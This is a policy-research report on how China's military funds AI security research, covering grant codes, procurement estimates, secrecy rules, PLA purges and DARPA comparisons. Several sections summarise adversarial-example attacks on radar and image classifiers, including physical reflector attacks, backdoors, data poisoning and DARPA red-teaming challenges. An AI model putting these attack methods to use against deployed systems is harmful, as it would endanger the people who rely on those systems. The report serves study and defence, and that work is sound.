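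Program names can also make funding hard to trace. The working-memory study also acknowledges the "PLA Air Force Equipment and Military Scientific Research Program", which sounds like the Equipment Development Department's work but belongs to the air force. "Science and Technology Commission" is more ambiguous, because Shanghai's city government also has a body with that name, which funds a lot of university research and is often abbreviated to STCSM in papers. 基础加强计划 has no standard English translation. It could reasonably be translated as "Basic Strengthening Program", "Foundation Strengthening Plan" or "Basic Enhancement Program", and someone who searched for one could miss papers that use the others.

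### One funding note in detail

*Shared and Unshared Feature Extraction in Major Depression During Music Listening* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2021) acknowledges funding from the National Natural Science Foundation, a university, a city and a funder listed as the "National Foundation in China". The first three are civilian. The fourth also sounds civilian, and a quick reader would probably take it for the National Natural Science Foundation.

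But the paper lists two grant codes for this "National Foundation", JCKY2019110B009 and 2020-JCJQ-JJ-252. The first points to SASTIND and the second to the basic strengthening program, probably its technical field fund. So the label covers two defence funders, and only the second belongs to the CMC. Searching the paper for "military", "Central Military Commission" or "Basic Strengthening" would not reveal this.

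It is harder to tell what the Commission was paying for. The researchers played a 512-second tango by Astor Piazzolla to 20 people with major depression and 19 healthy people, and recorded their brain activity with a 64-electrode cap. They arranged each group's data in a four-way table by electrode, frequency, time and participant. The patients' table had about 83 million entries (64 × 130 × 500 × 20).

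They then approximated each table as the sum of a few simple components. A component might be activity at the back of the head, at about ten cycles a second, that rises and falls with the beat and is stronger in some people than in others. The method required certain components to have the same location, frequency and timing in both groups, and let the others differ. It found two components that the groups shared, one that only the healthy group had and two that only the patients had.

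The Commission may have supported this work because the same analysis could help to spot tired pilots or stressed drone operators from their brain signals. Or it may have wanted the mathematics, which also works on other data with many dimensions, such as radar recordings. The grant may also have been for a different project, with the laboratory listing every grant it had at the time. The project's title would help to settle this, but outsiders can't look it up from the grant code.

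The two defence codes appear to be from 2019 and 2020, but the paper came out in December 2021. The technical field fund supports projects for up to three years, and peer review adds more time. Many papers published in 2025 and 2026 therefore probably reflect topics that officials chose between about 2021 and 2024. A new interest in protecting language models might not show up in acknowledgements until later.

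### Adversarial research without a CMC code

Three of the seven papers on adversarial examples are about recognising targets in radar images, which is plainly a military problem. Synthetic aperture radar (SAR) combines the echoes that a moving aircraft or satellite collects into a detailed image, even at night or through cloud. A neural network can then label objects in the image, and an opponent would want to make it label them incorrectly.

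The most recent paper, *Optimal Adversarial Sample Generation Method in SAR ATR* (Su, Quan and colleagues, 2025), describes a way to generate radar images that mislead automatic target recognition (ATR) networks. The method jointly optimises how well an image misleads the network and how closely it resembles the original. These goals conflict, because a larger alteration is more likely to work but also easier to notice. The paper presents the research as a way to find weaknesses in recognition systems and make them more robust, although the same images would also interest someone planning an attack.

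Quan, the contact author, has an email address at the National University of Defense Technology, which belongs to the PLA, but the only funding the paper acknowledges is one grant from the National Natural Science Foundation. *雷达像智能识别对抗研究进展* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), a review by five researchers at the university's College of Electronic Science, also acknowledges only one grant from the foundation. It covers attacks and defences for two-dimensional radar images and for one-dimensional profiles, which show how strongly a target reflects at each distance from the radar. Its keywords include backdoor attacks.

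These two papers are a strong reason not to treat a missing military code as evidence of no military support. The PLA presumably pays these researchers' salaries and provides their laboratories, but neither is a grant, so neither would normally appear in a funding note. The researchers may also have had a CMC grant that they didn't mention. The papers show that researchers at a PLA university can study attacks on target recognition, publish the results and credit only a civilian funder.

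Gao and colleagues use 对抗 in both senses when listing their research interests. One lists "intelligent adversarial attack and defence" (智能对抗攻击与防御), and another lists "radar countermeasures" (雷达对抗).

The third radar paper, *SAR目标识别对抗攻击综述* (Ruan, Cui and colleagues, 2024), surveys attacks from the digital domain to the physical one. In a digital attack, the attacker changes the pixels of a finished radar image, which in practice means breaking into the system that handles it. In a physical attack, the attacker changes what the radar records, for example by placing reflectors around a vehicle. An army could carry out a physical attack without access to the enemy's computers. The paper acknowledges two National Natural Science Foundation grants whose numbers begin with 42, which puts them under earth sciences, so a search limited to computer science grants would miss them.

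The other four papers are about ordinary images:

- *Adversarial Examples Detection with Enhanced Image Difference Features* (2023) uses a method that increases contrast within small patches of an image, which can make an attacker's faint alterations easier to detect.
- *To Make Yourself Invisible with Adversarial Semantic Contours* (2023), from Tsinghua University, is about hiding objects from detection software by altering the image along their outlines.
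- *Towards Defending against Adversarial Examples via Attack-Invariant Features* (2021) looks for features of an image that stay the same whichever attack someone uses, so that a defence might also work against unfamiliar attacks.
- *Improving the Transferability of Adversarial Examples With a Noise Data Enhancement Framework* uses images from a 2017 attack competition to develop alterations that fool models other than the one the attacker worked with. An attacker needs this when the opponent's model is out of reach.

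| Paper | Funding acknowledged |
|---|---|
| Su and colleagues | National Natural Science Foundation (NSFC) 62471471 |
| Gao and colleagues | NSFC 61921001 |
| Ruan and colleagues | NSFC 42171458, 42271481 |
| *Adversarial Examples Detection with Enhanced Image Difference Features* | NSFC 62172001, 62076147 |
| *To Make Yourself Invisible with Adversarial Semantic Contours* | Three National Key R&D grants; seven from NSFC, including 62076147; Beijing and Shanghai grants; Tsinghua programs, two of them with Alibaba and OPPO |
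| *Towards Defending against Adversarial Examples via Attack-Invariant Features* | National Key R&D 2018AAA0103202; six NSFC grants; Australian and Hong Kong research councils; university funds |
| *Improving the Transferability of Adversarial Examples With a Noise Data Enhancement Framework* | National Key R&D 2017YFB1002502; NSFC 61701089, 61601518, 61372172 |

The same civilian grant, number 62076147, supported a paper on detecting altered images and a paper on hiding objects from a detector. If the CMC funded a similar project, a reader couldn't tell from the code in one paper whether the project as a whole was for defence or attack. They would need to find the project's other papers, which a shared code makes possible.

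A grant from the NSFC, the civilian foundation, can include defence money. Three of the seven NSFC grant numbers in the Tsinghua paper begin with U, which marks joint funds that a partner organisation helps to pay for. The partners are often provinces or companies, but one such fund, NSAF, is shared with the China Academy of Engineering Physics, which develops nuclear weapons. However, none of the three numbers has the usual NSAF format, and NSAF isn't a CMC program.

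Finding no CMC code in seven papers is very weak evidence that such codes are rare. If one in ten Chinese papers on adversarial examples acknowledged a CMC program, a random sample of seven would still contain none of them 48% of the time (0.9⁷ ≈ 0.48). If the share were one in three, the sample would miss them all about 6% of the time. These seven papers also came from a semantic search, not a random sample, and three of them were from one journal.

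A better test would be to record every JCJQ-format code in the funding notes of all articles on adversarial examples that the *Journal of Radars* and a few computing journals published in 2025 and 2026, then do the same for articles on ordinary image recognition. Without that comparison, a result such as "8% of robustness papers have a CMC code" would be hard to interpret, since the figure might also be 8% for image recognition in general. Chinese databases that let users search the funding field would make the work much quicker.

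### What a CMC code would prove

If a 2026 paper on protecting drone classifiers from altered images acknowledged a code in the JCJQ format, that would be good evidence that at least one author had a grant from the basic strengthening program. It would be weaker evidence that the Commission had asked for work on AI security, because the grant might be for drone navigation and the paper a student's side project.

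A grant's contribution is harder to judge when a paper has more funders. The Tsinghua paper acknowledges 12 numbered grants and several unnumbered university programs. If a CMC grant were the thirteenth, an analyst could credit the CMC with one-thirteenth of the paper, or with all of it because the CMC had helped. Neither method would measure the grant's contribution, since the money might have paid for the main experiments or for nothing in the paper.

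Some papers, such as *Towards Defending against Adversarial Examples via Attack-Invariant Features*, give the initials of the people each grant supported. In that paper, the Australian money went to one author and the National Key R&D money to three others. If every team did this, it would be much easier to tell whether a CMC grant supported the person who designed a defence or a co-author who helped with one experiment. It would also be fairer to foreign co-authors. For example, Wang and colleagues list a Finnish university among their affiliations, but this is no reason to think that the university received money from the CMC.

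A laboratory with a three-year grant may also add the grant's code to every paper it publishes in that time, partly because it has to show the funder results. This would inflate a count of CMC-funded papers. Authors who leave out a code, or hide it behind a label like "National Foundation in China", would lower the count. It is unclear which effect is larger, and the balance could change from year to year. Even a steady rise in the number of codes might therefore reflect changes in how authors acknowledge funding rather than more research.

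The largest bias is probably towards work that the funder allows people to publish. A journal can publish a proof about why classifiers are sensitive to small changes, but almost certainly not a test of how often a particular missile's seeker mistakes a decoy for a ship. Papers are therefore a better guide to early-stage research than to anything close to a weapon, and they could suggest that the CMC mostly funds theory even if it spends far more on testing.

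Researchers' web pages could fill some of these gaps, because they often list a project's title, dates and sponsor, and the researcher's role. A title such as "Defending target recognition against adversarial examples", next to the name of a CMC program, would be better evidence of the project's purpose than a code in a paper. But labels on these pages can also mislead. For example, a staff page at China University of Mining and Technology credits a joint fund project to the Ministry of Education.

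## How much money reaches AI security research?

Open sources give the size of some grants and topic lists, but not enough information to estimate the CMC's total spending on AI security research. Neither the 2022 topic list nor CSET's three studies of military purchasing gives a total. The best-known number, an estimate that the PLA spends more than $1.6 billion a year on AI, covers equipment purchases.

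### Adding up the 2022 list

The spending caps on the 2022 list of open pre-research topics add up to 303.2 million yuan, or about $45 million at that year's exchange rate. The smallest cap is 1.5 million yuan, for a wearable device that warns soldiers of danger by vibrating, and the largest is 20 million. The mean is 4.6 million yuan, slightly above the median of 4 million, because a few chip projects have high caps. The four largest caps, for two processors, a memory chip and a high-speed chip interface, make up about a sixth of the total.

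The share for security depends on what counts.

| What counts as security | Topics | Caps (million yuan) | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Making AI models harder to fool | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| Training models jointly on secret data | 1 | 2.8 | 0.9% |
| Security of any kind | 6 | 29.4 | 9.7% |
| Security of any kind, plus drone video under jamming | 7 | 34.4 | 11.3% |

Nearly all of the 29.4 million yuan is for protecting processors, operating systems and encryption. The 9.7% therefore measures funding for conventional computer security, and quoting it as the share for AI security would be misleading.

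The total of 303.2 million yuan is spread over three years. Nine of the topics run for two years and the other 57 for three. If the winners spent their money evenly, the list would cost about 106 million yuan in each of the first two years and 90 million in the third. But if the issuer published a similar list every year, projects from several lists would overlap, and yearly spending would level off at around 303 million yuan. A single list isn't enough to tell which estimate is closer to actual yearly spending.

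Actual spending may also have been lower than the caps. The Equipment Development Department probably issued the list, and its 2017 review rules rewarded some applicants for bidding up to 20% below a cap. If the same rules applied in 2022 and every winner bid 20% below its cap, the total would fall to about 243 million yuan.

It would be a bigger mistake to treat this list as a sample of everything the CMC funds. The list is mostly about hardware, so it would be a poor basis for estimating the military's spending on AI security.

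### Where the $1.6 billion comes from

The $1.6 billion estimate comes from *Harnessed Lightning* (Fedasiuk, Melot and Murphy, 2021). The researchers started with 66,207 procurement records that PLA units and state-owned defence companies published between 30 March and 1 December 2020. Of these, 18,354 were public notices of contract awards for equipment, including software. A search for 14 keywords, such as "intelligent" and "unmanned", found 523 contracts. The researchers discarded 180 that had no clear connection to AI, such as one for automatic drilling equipment, which left 343, or 1.9% of the 18,354 notices.

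They then estimated the PLA's spending on equipment. China last published a detailed breakdown of its defence budget for 2017, when 41% went to equipment. The same share of the official 2021 budget, $209 billion, is about $86 billion. The last step was to multiply the two results:

0.019 × $86 billion ≈ $1.6 billion.

The 1.9% is a share of the number of contracts, which can differ greatly from the share of their value. Suppose a military signs 98 contracts for aircraft at $50 million each and two for AI software at $240,000 each. AI accounts for 2% of the contracts but only about 0.01% of the money. The $240,000 is the approximate average for the 205 AI contracts with a published price, and a large part of any equipment budget goes to ships, aircraft and missiles.

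Fedasiuk and colleagues called their $1.6 billion estimate a floor because the most expensive AI projects are probably classified and because research and development would add to the total. Both reasons are reasonable, but the figure isn't a strict minimum because, as the researchers state, the estimate holds only if public contracts reflect the PLA's priorities.

Other calculations from the same data give very different answers. AI accounted for 5% of the contracts awarded by the PLA's five main service branches, which would imply $4.3 billion a year. But the priced AI contracts add up to only $49 million, or about $120 million when scaled up to include the unpriced contracts and a full 12 months, so more than 90% of the $1.6 billion estimate is extrapolation.

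An endnote misprints the total value of the priced contracts as 3.5 billion yuan. The correct figure is about 350 million yuan, equivalent to $49 million.

The estimate is now mainly of historical interest, since the contracts predate ChatGPT by two years. It is also little help in measuring funding for AI security. The researchers sorted the contracts into seven uses of AI, the largest being autonomous vehicles (35%) and intelligence and surveillance (18%), and none of the seven was protecting AI itself. They put cybersecurity under information and electronic warfare, where the main example was a platform that used AI to give early warning of cyberattacks.

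An air force contract for "trusted radar target detection" might have involved robustness, though "trusted" could simply mean dependable. CSET has put the 2020 award data on GitHub, so someone could count such cases from the titles.

An earlier CSET analysis, cited in *Harnessed Lightning*, comes closer to measuring research spending. It estimated that China spent no more than about 19 billion yuan ($2.7 billion) on defence-related AI research in 2018, "and possibly much less". The estimate does not separate out spending by the CMC or spending on AI security.

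### Who won the contracts of 2023 and 2024?

*Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, 2025) covers 2,857 AI-related award notices from January 2023 to December 2024. The 2,090 notices that included a price added up to $535.5 million, or about $256,000 each. This total comes from actual contract values, while the $1.6 billion is extrapolated from the defence budget, so the two aren't comparable. The total is also incomplete because the data excludes classified contracts and is missing some notices from the first four months of 2023.

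The notices named 1,560 winners. McFaul and colleagues looked more closely at the 338 that had won at least two contracts.

| Type of winner | Number | Value of priced contracts | Average | Contracts without a price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State-owned companies | 40 | $242.9 million | $747,000 | 21% |
| Companies that report no state ownership | 243 | $100.8 million | $170,000 | 22% |
| Universities and research institutes | 55 | $43.4 million | $161,000 | 36% |

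The state-owned electronics group CETC won 90 contracts, the most of any company. The Chinese Academy of Sciences and its affiliates won 92, worth at least $19.8 million. Seven universities with close ties to the defence industry together won 114. Companies that reported no state ownership won 764 contracts, more than either of the other groups, but these were typically much smaller than those won by state-owned companies.

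The study doesn't have a category for security, so it can't show what share of the money went there. A few titles are suggestive:

- Beijing Jiaotong University won a contract for software to analyse uncertainty in neural networks trained by reinforcement learning. Such software might warn that a drone's steering program is guessing because the terrain is unfamiliar. McFaul and colleagues thought the project was probably meant to help assess robustness.
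- Tsinghua University won one for software that generates virtual targets for drones. The title includes both "AI" and 对抗, so the targets could be designed to fool a drone's recognition model, or they could just be opponents in a simulated battle.
- Shanghai Jiao Tong University won one for research on controlling a neural network that makes decisions. The title doesn't show whether an attacker was part of the problem.

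Even if all three were about AI security, they would be about 0.1% of the notices. That isn't an estimate of the true share, because McFaul and colleagues chose their examples to illustrate who the suppliers were. Their search terms included "adversarial training" and "malicious sample", but they don't report how many notices matched each term. Those counts would be a good start for measuring the share.

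### Why purchases don't convert into grants

Both studies mostly describe what PLA units and defence companies bought. The two CMC organs that fund early-stage research could have paid for some of it, but neither study reports their spending separately. Fedasiuk and colleagues give one of the few direct links. They report that DataExa, which sells war-gaming and decision-support software, listed the CMC Science and Technology Commission as a client. The Commission may have bought a finished product or paid for research, and the amount isn't public.

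The purchases also differ in kind from research grants. Many were for drones, simulators or data systems, and a $500,000 drone order counts as AI spending even if it involved no research. McFaul and colleagues write that the contracts won by some civilian universities "are not for basic research". But some contracts were for algorithms that a university still had to develop, so subtracting all the purchases from the total would also remove some research.

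Adding grants and purchases together could count the same money twice. Purchases can include research, such as the outsourced applied research on AI for rockets in one 2020 notice. If a military institute wins a research grant and uses part of it to hire a company, that money could appear once as a grant and again as a contract. State-owned companies were both buyers and suppliers in 2020, so adding up contract values alone can also count money twice.

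Secrecy also affects the totals, because about a quarter of the 66,207 records from 2020 were classified as confidential or secret. Adding the more than 9,000 requests that Probasco and colleagues reviewed wouldn't help, because a request isn't yet spending and some probably led to contracts that are already in the 2023–2024 award data.

People have already confused purchases with research. The South China Morning Post ran the headline *Chinese military may have an edge over US on artificial intelligence research*, but the report it covered, *Harnessed Lightning* by Fedasiuk and colleagues, was mainly about purchases. The article also says that the PLA's spending may be higher than America's, whereas Fedasiuk and colleagues called the two roughly equal.

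Even "roughly equal" may overstate China's relative spending, because the Chinese estimate includes drones and other autonomous systems. The American figure for 2020 was $0.8–1.3 billion for AI alone, but $2.5–4.8 billion with unmanned and autonomous systems included.

The same numbers could produce several other false estimates.

| False estimate | Calculation | Main error |
|---|---|---|
| $1.6 billion a year for military AI research | Takes the floor from *Harnessed Lightning* as research spending | The figure is for equipment |
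| $155 million a year for AI security | 9.7% of $1.6 billion | The 9.7% is for conventional computer security on a list of mostly hardware topics |
| 1.8 billion yuan a year for AI security research | 9.7% of 19 billion yuan | Same error, applied to a ceiling that may be far too high |
| $22 million a year in CMC grants to universities and institutes | Half of the $43.4 million they won in 2023 and 2024 | These were procurement contracts, and the CMC organs may not have paid for them |
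| Nothing at all | No topic on the 2022 list is about AI robustness | The list leaves out classified topics and other programs |

### What a real program might cost

Grant sizes are a better guide to scale. In the round that the Nanchang university guide describes, the Science and Technology Commission's technical field fund offered 403 topics, and each grant was worth at most 3 million yuan. If each topic led to one grant, the round would have cost no more than about 1.2 billion yuan ($180 million) over three years for all subjects. If, say, ten of the topics were about AI security, they would have received at most 30 million yuan.

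A serious effort could therefore be cheap. Twenty university groups with three-year grants of 3 million yuan each could do a lot of work on adversarial examples and data poisoning for a total of 60 million yuan, or about $3 million a year. Testing defences on real weapons could cost far more.

Spending on that scale would be too small to detect in the estimates of total military AI spending. AI's share of the 2020 contracts was 1.87%, and rounding it to 1.9% raises the estimate of yearly spending by about $27 million, nine times the yearly cost of those 20 grants.

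## Does the public record still describe the programs, and what is withheld?

The public record probably still gives a fair idea of how the CMC Science and Technology Commission and the Equipment Development Department fund research, but it is too old to show which topics they fund now. Most of the useful documents date from 2017 to 2023. Since then, China has revised its secrecy law, and the Party has expelled former heads of both organs. No public evidence shows that the expulsions changed how much AI security research either organ funds.

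Even without those changes, the documents would be out of date. The Department's 2017 review rules, the 2022 topic list and the 2023 Huiyan call all came out under earlier five-year plans. A new plan began in 2026, according to Xinhua's *Communique of the Fifth Plenary Session of the 20th Central Committee* (2026), and a new plan normally brings new research topics. Officials choosing those topics in 2025 would have seen PLA units adopting language models, so the topics could easily include attacks on such models. No topic list from the new plan is easy to find.

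### Who decides what is secret

China's State Secrets Law, as revised in February 2024, defines a state secret as a matter of national security or national interest that, for a set period, only certain people may know. In most fields, the state secrecy bureau decides which kinds of information qualify, alone or with other agencies. According to the bureau's 2025 classification rules, *国家秘密定密管理规定*, the CMC decides for military matters. Each field has a catalogue that classifies each item as top secret (绝密), highly secret (机密) or secret (秘密), and gives how long it stays secret and who may know it. The military catalogue doesn't appear to be public, so outsiders can't check whether it covers, for example, the failure rate of a ship classifier.

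The 2025 rules distinguish original from derivative classification. For example, an official makes an original classification by marking a research topic secret because it names a drone that confuses decoys with real tanks. If a university team wins the topic and writes a report on how often its improved classifier still makes that mistake, the report may be secret by derivation because it comes from a classified task. Under the rules, officials should also classify as little as possible, so the team might still be able to publish a general proof from the same project.

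Universities add their own rules. Nanchang Hangkong University, whose website hosted the funding guide that describes the Commission's technical field fund, issued *国防科研项目定密办法* (Measures for Determining the Secrecy of Defence Research Projects) in 2015. Under these rules, a project keeps any secrecy level it arrives with. If it has none, it is in principle not secret, but the university can still put it in a fourth category, "internal control" (内控), if it might involve secrets or affect the university's interests. Staff must then manage it much like a classified project and keep its core content off internet-connected computers.

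A defence project can therefore be missing from the web without containing a state secret. Northwest A&F University's secrecy rules, *西北农林科技大学保密工作暂行办法*, posted in July 2026, have a similar class for "internal matters" (内部事项). They also make the university's secrecy committee responsible for approving publicity and outside exchanges. Such a committee might let researchers publish a paper on adversarial examples but prefer that they leave out the military funder. This could explain vague acknowledgements such as "National Foundation in China", although there is no direct evidence for it.

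Organisations that do classified weapons research also need a secrecy qualification. Beijing University of Chemical Technology (北京化工大学, 2017) revised five sets of secrecy rules, partly to comply with the 2016 measures for granting these qualifications. The process is demanding enough that applicants hire consultants, and in 2022 a Beijing association published a standard for the consultants' services, *武器装备科研生产单位保密资格认定咨询服务规范*. Holders of the first-class qualification work on the most sensitive equipment. CISTEC, a Japanese centre for trade security, gives examples that include the manufacturer of the DF-4 intercontinental missile and an institute that develops inertial navigation.

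A university that depends on such a qualification risks a lot and gains little by posting a sensitive call on its website, so its staff may be more cautious than the law requires. The State Council's 2024 implementing regulations forbid agencies to classify information that must be public by law, but this probably does little to keep military research topics public, since there is no obvious legal duty to publish them.

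### What is missing

For AI security, the most useful missing document would be a full list of topics, but other records would answer different questions.

| Missing record | What is available instead | What it would help to settle |
|---|---|---|
| Full topic guides | Open topics, and for one fund the number of topics on each list | Whether either organ has asked for research on protecting AI models |
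| Winners | Grant codes in some papers, and entries on researchers' web pages | Which teams do the work, and whether they have close ties to a weapons program |
| Budgets | Maximum grants and caps on open topics | What share of the money goes to AI security |
| Reviews | The Department's 2017 scoring rules | Whether reviewers favour robustness, or attacks, or neither |
| Results | Papers that the authors were free to publish | Whether any defence works on the PLA's own sensors |

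Outsiders can sometimes infer part of what is withheld. For example, they can guess roughly what the unlisted project 31511060401 was for, but not its budget or who won it.

Ordinary military purchases are much easier to study than the Commission's grants. Award notices name the winners, so McFaul and colleagues could rank them. They found that 11 of the 15 most successful were state-owned companies or research institutions tied to the defence sector. Nobody outside the system can produce a similar ranking for the grants.

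Of these records, reviews and results would reveal the most, but they also have the strongest case for secrecy. If a reviewer wrote that a defence failed whenever an attacker used a certain pattern of reflectors, an opponent could build those reflectors. Publishing a list of past topics in general terms would be far less risky.

### Has access narrowed since 2022?

The public record probably still describes the programs. The evidence of withholding is stronger for company records and academic databases than for research calls. In *The Private Firms Powering China's Military AI Push* (The Diplomat, 2026), policy analyst Charles Sun wrote that Beijing had already restricted overseas access to company registrations, court records and academic repositories, and warned that military procurement data might be next. Some of that data is already gone, including the thousands of PLA requests behind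 CSET's study of the military's AI wish list.

Losing access to the academic repositories may do the most damage to research on CMC grants. Chinese journals often print the full funding note in Chinese, including the program's proper name. Foreign readers who can't search these journals have to rely on English-language papers and loose translations.

The revised Law on Guarding State Secrets also took effect on 1 May 2024, and the State Council's 74 articles of implementing rules followed on 1 September, according to Xinhua's *China unveils rules for implementing Law on Guarding State Secrets* (2024). NPC Observer's *Law on Guarding State Secrets 2024 Revision Comparison Chart* (2024) compares the new text with the 2010 version. One addition to the law covers "work secrets", which are not state secrets but could still do some harm if leaked. Geopolitechs' *Will China's revised State Secrets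 Law add risks for foreign businesses?* argues that the concept mainly applies to government staff. If so, it could well apply to officials who handle research calls, and give them a reason to withhold a topic list that carries no secrecy mark.

The PLA can be strict about announcements. In March 2024 it disqualified China Far East International, a tendering company that had run purchases for the Strategic Support Force, as Wang reported in *China's military disqualifies procurement company for 'serious risks' of leaked secrets*. The company's offences included forwarding large amounts of "procurement announcement materials" by email and WeChat, and storing confidential documents on unprotected computers, which may have mattered more. Still, anyone in a university research office who was thinking of posting a military call online would probably have seen this as a warning.

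Much was already hidden by 2022, including more than half of the navy's topics in 2017 and probably most of those in the Commission's technical field fund. Some useful material has appeared since, such as the swarm laboratory's 2025 guide and thousands of award notices from 2023 and 2024. The 2025 classification rules even include a vague instruction for officials to make reasonable use of information easier.

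A count of the open and restricted research calls on the same website for each year since 2020 would settle the question, but no such count seems to exist.

### The investigations since 2023

In July 2023 the Equipment Development Department asked the public to report procurement corruption dating back to 2017, according to AFP's *Chinese military dept launches procurement corruption probe* (2023). The Standard reported that the department listed eight types of violation, including "actively leaking secrets" and "unfair handling of matters". OSW, a Polish research centre, says in *China: anti-corruption campaign in the People's Liberation Army* (2024) that the investigation also covered helping companies win tenders. A few days before the department's request, the CMC had announced an algorithm that checks senior officers' income, assets and decisions for signs of corruption.

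The starting date suggested a link to Li Shangfu, who became the Department's director in 2017 and was defence minister by the time of the appeal. Li disappeared from public view in August 2023 and was removed as minister that October. The Party expelled him in June 2024 on what Radio Free Asia's *China's Communist Party expels ex-defense chief, predecessor in graft probe* described as corruption charges. In May 2026 a military court found him guilty of taking and offering bribes and sentenced him to death with a two-year reprieve, according to JURIST's *China military court hands down suspended death sentence to former defense ministers* (2026). The sentence will become life imprisonment after two years.

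The official statement on Li's sentence gave no amounts, so it is hard to tell how much of the bribery concerned equipment. The US Army War College's Strategic Studies Institute had earlier distinguished two likely kinds of bribery in the PLA, one for promotions and the other in procurement and weapons development. It considered Li's years at the Department relevant to the second kind.

Zhang Youxia ran the Department before Li and later became a vice chairman of the CMC. The authorities put Zhang under investigation in January 2026, and the Party expelled him and Liu Zhenli, chief of staff of the Joint Staff Department, on 21 September. The findings in Xinhua's *Zhang Youxia, Liu Zhenli expelled from CPC, military* (2026) concern cliques, disloyalty, bribes and help with promotions, and don't mention equipment research.

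The Science and Technology Commission's first two directors are also no longer on the member lists of China's national academies. In August 2026 the Chinese Academy of Engineering removed Vice Admiral Zhao Xiaozhe's profile from its list without an announcement, according to Caixin's *Ex-Directors of China's Military Tech Commission Lose Elite Academic Titles* (2026). Caixin's Chinese report describes Zhao as a specialist in command-and-control information systems who joined the academy in 2011. His predecessor, Liu Guozhi, had also disappeared from the Chinese Academy of Sciences' list. His removal doesn't show what, if anything, Liu did wrong.

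On 29 October 2026 the Central Committee confirmed the expulsion of 33 members and alternates. 蕃新聞's *33人遭開除黨籍軍方占16人 解放軍報喊從嚴治黨* (2026) lists Zhao among the military figures. The Taiwanese report calls him a former deputy director of the Commission, while Caixin calls him a former director. He held both posts.

The campaign has also affected leaders of the defence industry. Radio Free Asia's *五中全会公布处分大批军工领导* (2026) counted four, from fields including nuclear technology and space, among those disciplined at the October meeting. Scholars it consulted thought most of the fallen defence-industry leaders were probably connected with Zhang Youxia. Caixin's *Three Top Defense Scientists Removed From China's Elite Engineering Academy* (2026) reported that in March the academy had quietly removed three other defence scientists, all former executives at large state-owned groups.

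### Bans on suppliers and universities

The military has also been punishing organisations that bid for its contracts. On 8 February 2026, the PLA's procurement website published a penalty against Shanxi 100 Trust Information Technology, a private company in Shanxi province with 266 staff. According to Sun, the company had submitted falsified bidding materials. The Cyberspace Force's procurement department banned the company, its legal representative and its bidding agent from all military procurement for a year.

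100 Trust had clearance for classified projects and had won some of the PLA's largest contracts for integrating DeepSeek's language models into military systems. If such a company can fake its bid materials, buyers may also have trouble checking a supplier's claims about how secure its AI is. But the notice concerned a bid and didn't accuse the company of selling insecure models. Neither of the CMC's two research funders issued the notice, and there is no sign that 100 Trust held one of their grants.

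Companies that sell conventional computer security have received similar penalties. SecurityWeek's *China's Top Cybersecurity Firms Hit by Mounting Military Procurement Bans* reports on research by the threat intelligence group Natto Thoughts, which found at least 21 penalties between 2021 and 2026. One company, Beijing TopSec, received a lifetime ban in January 2026. The cases involved misconduct in bidding, not faulty products. The military also keeps a private list for early warnings, so the public cases are only part of the total.

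Bans on universities are more relevant to research. In November 2025, according to NTD's *China's Military Blacklists Elite Defense Universities* (2025), the PLA permanently barred Beijing Institute of Technology from its procurement for rigging bids. Harbin Institute of Technology, Harbin Engineering University and an institute of the Chinese Academy of Sciences received three-year bans, and Beijing Jiaotong University received a two-year ban. The projects involved simulation modules and algorithms for linking intelligence data. Beijing Jiaotong also won a contract to analyse uncertainty in neural networks, so at least one banned institution had done work close to AI robustness.

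This report calls for some caution because NTD belongs to the same media group as The Epoch Times, which fiercely opposes the Chinese Communist Party. NTD also attributes the bans both to the Central Theater Command and to a bureau of the General Staff Department, which Xi abolished in 2016. However, NTD gives a date and exact penalties for named institutions, which would be easy to disprove. According to NTD, the notices disappeared from the website's public list within three days, but a search could still find them. If so, anyone who later checked only the list would have missed them.

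### Did the purges affect research funding?

The procurement bans are the only documented effect on who can compete for military research. They stop a university from bidding for contracts, but they may not stop its professors from applying for grants from the Commission or the Department, such as basic strengthening grants. The rules that determine this aren't public.

Other effects are plausible but undocumented. New leaders may have reviewed old projects, or officials may have become slower to sign contracts for fear that an investigator would later question their choice of team. JURIST cites an assessment by the International Institute for Strategic Studies that the purges had left serious gaps in China's command structure, and an American defence department report that the dismissals of 2023 disrupted the PLA's modernisation. Neither finding is about early-stage research, where a three-year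 grant can continue even if the official who approved it is imprisoned.

Sun argues that the purges have weakened the offices and relationships that used to handle defence procurement, but also notes that purchases involving DeepSeek accelerated in 2025 as the purge worsened. This increase is a reason to doubt that the purges halted military AI work as a whole, though buying existing software is easier than managing years of research.

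Grant codes could eventually provide better evidence. If the Commission awarded far fewer grants in 2026, fewer papers from 2027 onwards should list codes beginning 2026-JCJQ, though a change in how authors acknowledge funding could also cause a drop.

### What American military funders publish

DARPA's SABER program (Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness) is a useful comparison because it deals with the security of AI in weapons. In its solicitation, *HR001125S0009 SABER*, DARPA asks for tools to "red-team" battlefield AI systems, including autonomous ground vehicles and aircraft. Red-teaming means attacking one's own systems to find their weaknesses.

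DARPA has also published its reasoning in *Sharpening AI Warfighting Advantage on the Battlefield* (2025), which points out that researchers have mostly demonstrated attacks on AI in laboratories, where they control the data and can see inside the model. An enemy usually can't do either. For example, a researcher with full access to a truck classifier can compute exactly which pixels to change, while an enemy soldier has to put a painted panel on a real truck and hope it works from an unknown angle, in rain, on a model nobody on that side has seen. Laboratory results could therefore overstate the danger, but they could also miss attacks that only work on the complete vehicle.

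Bidders could ask DARPA for details about its SABER program. Nathaniel Bastian, an army lieutenant colonel who manages the program, presented it at a meeting on 12 March 2025, and his slides are on DARPA's website. DARPA also answered at least 88 written questions in the program's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2025). *Frequently Asked Questions* explains that SABER covers discriminative AI, which sorts or detects things, but not large language models, and that tampering with the software environment in which a model runs counts as an attack. Nothing comparable is public for a CMC program on AI security, if there is one.

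The *AI Forge* report of June 2026 covers much more ground. DARPA wrote it with the US National Science Foundation (NSF), a civilian agency, and a government centre for AI standards. DARPA's *AI Forge* sets out 15 research challenges for university teams, five each on understanding how models work, keeping them under control, and making them robust to attack. The five on robustness are:

- training models that stay reliable even if someone has poisoned part of the data;
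- defending against attackers who probe a system repeatedly and adapt, including attackers that are themselves AI systems;
- keeping a group of AI agents working together after an enemy has taken over some of them;
- protecting models that go on learning after deployment;
- designing tests of robustness that officials can rely on when deciding whether to deploy a system.

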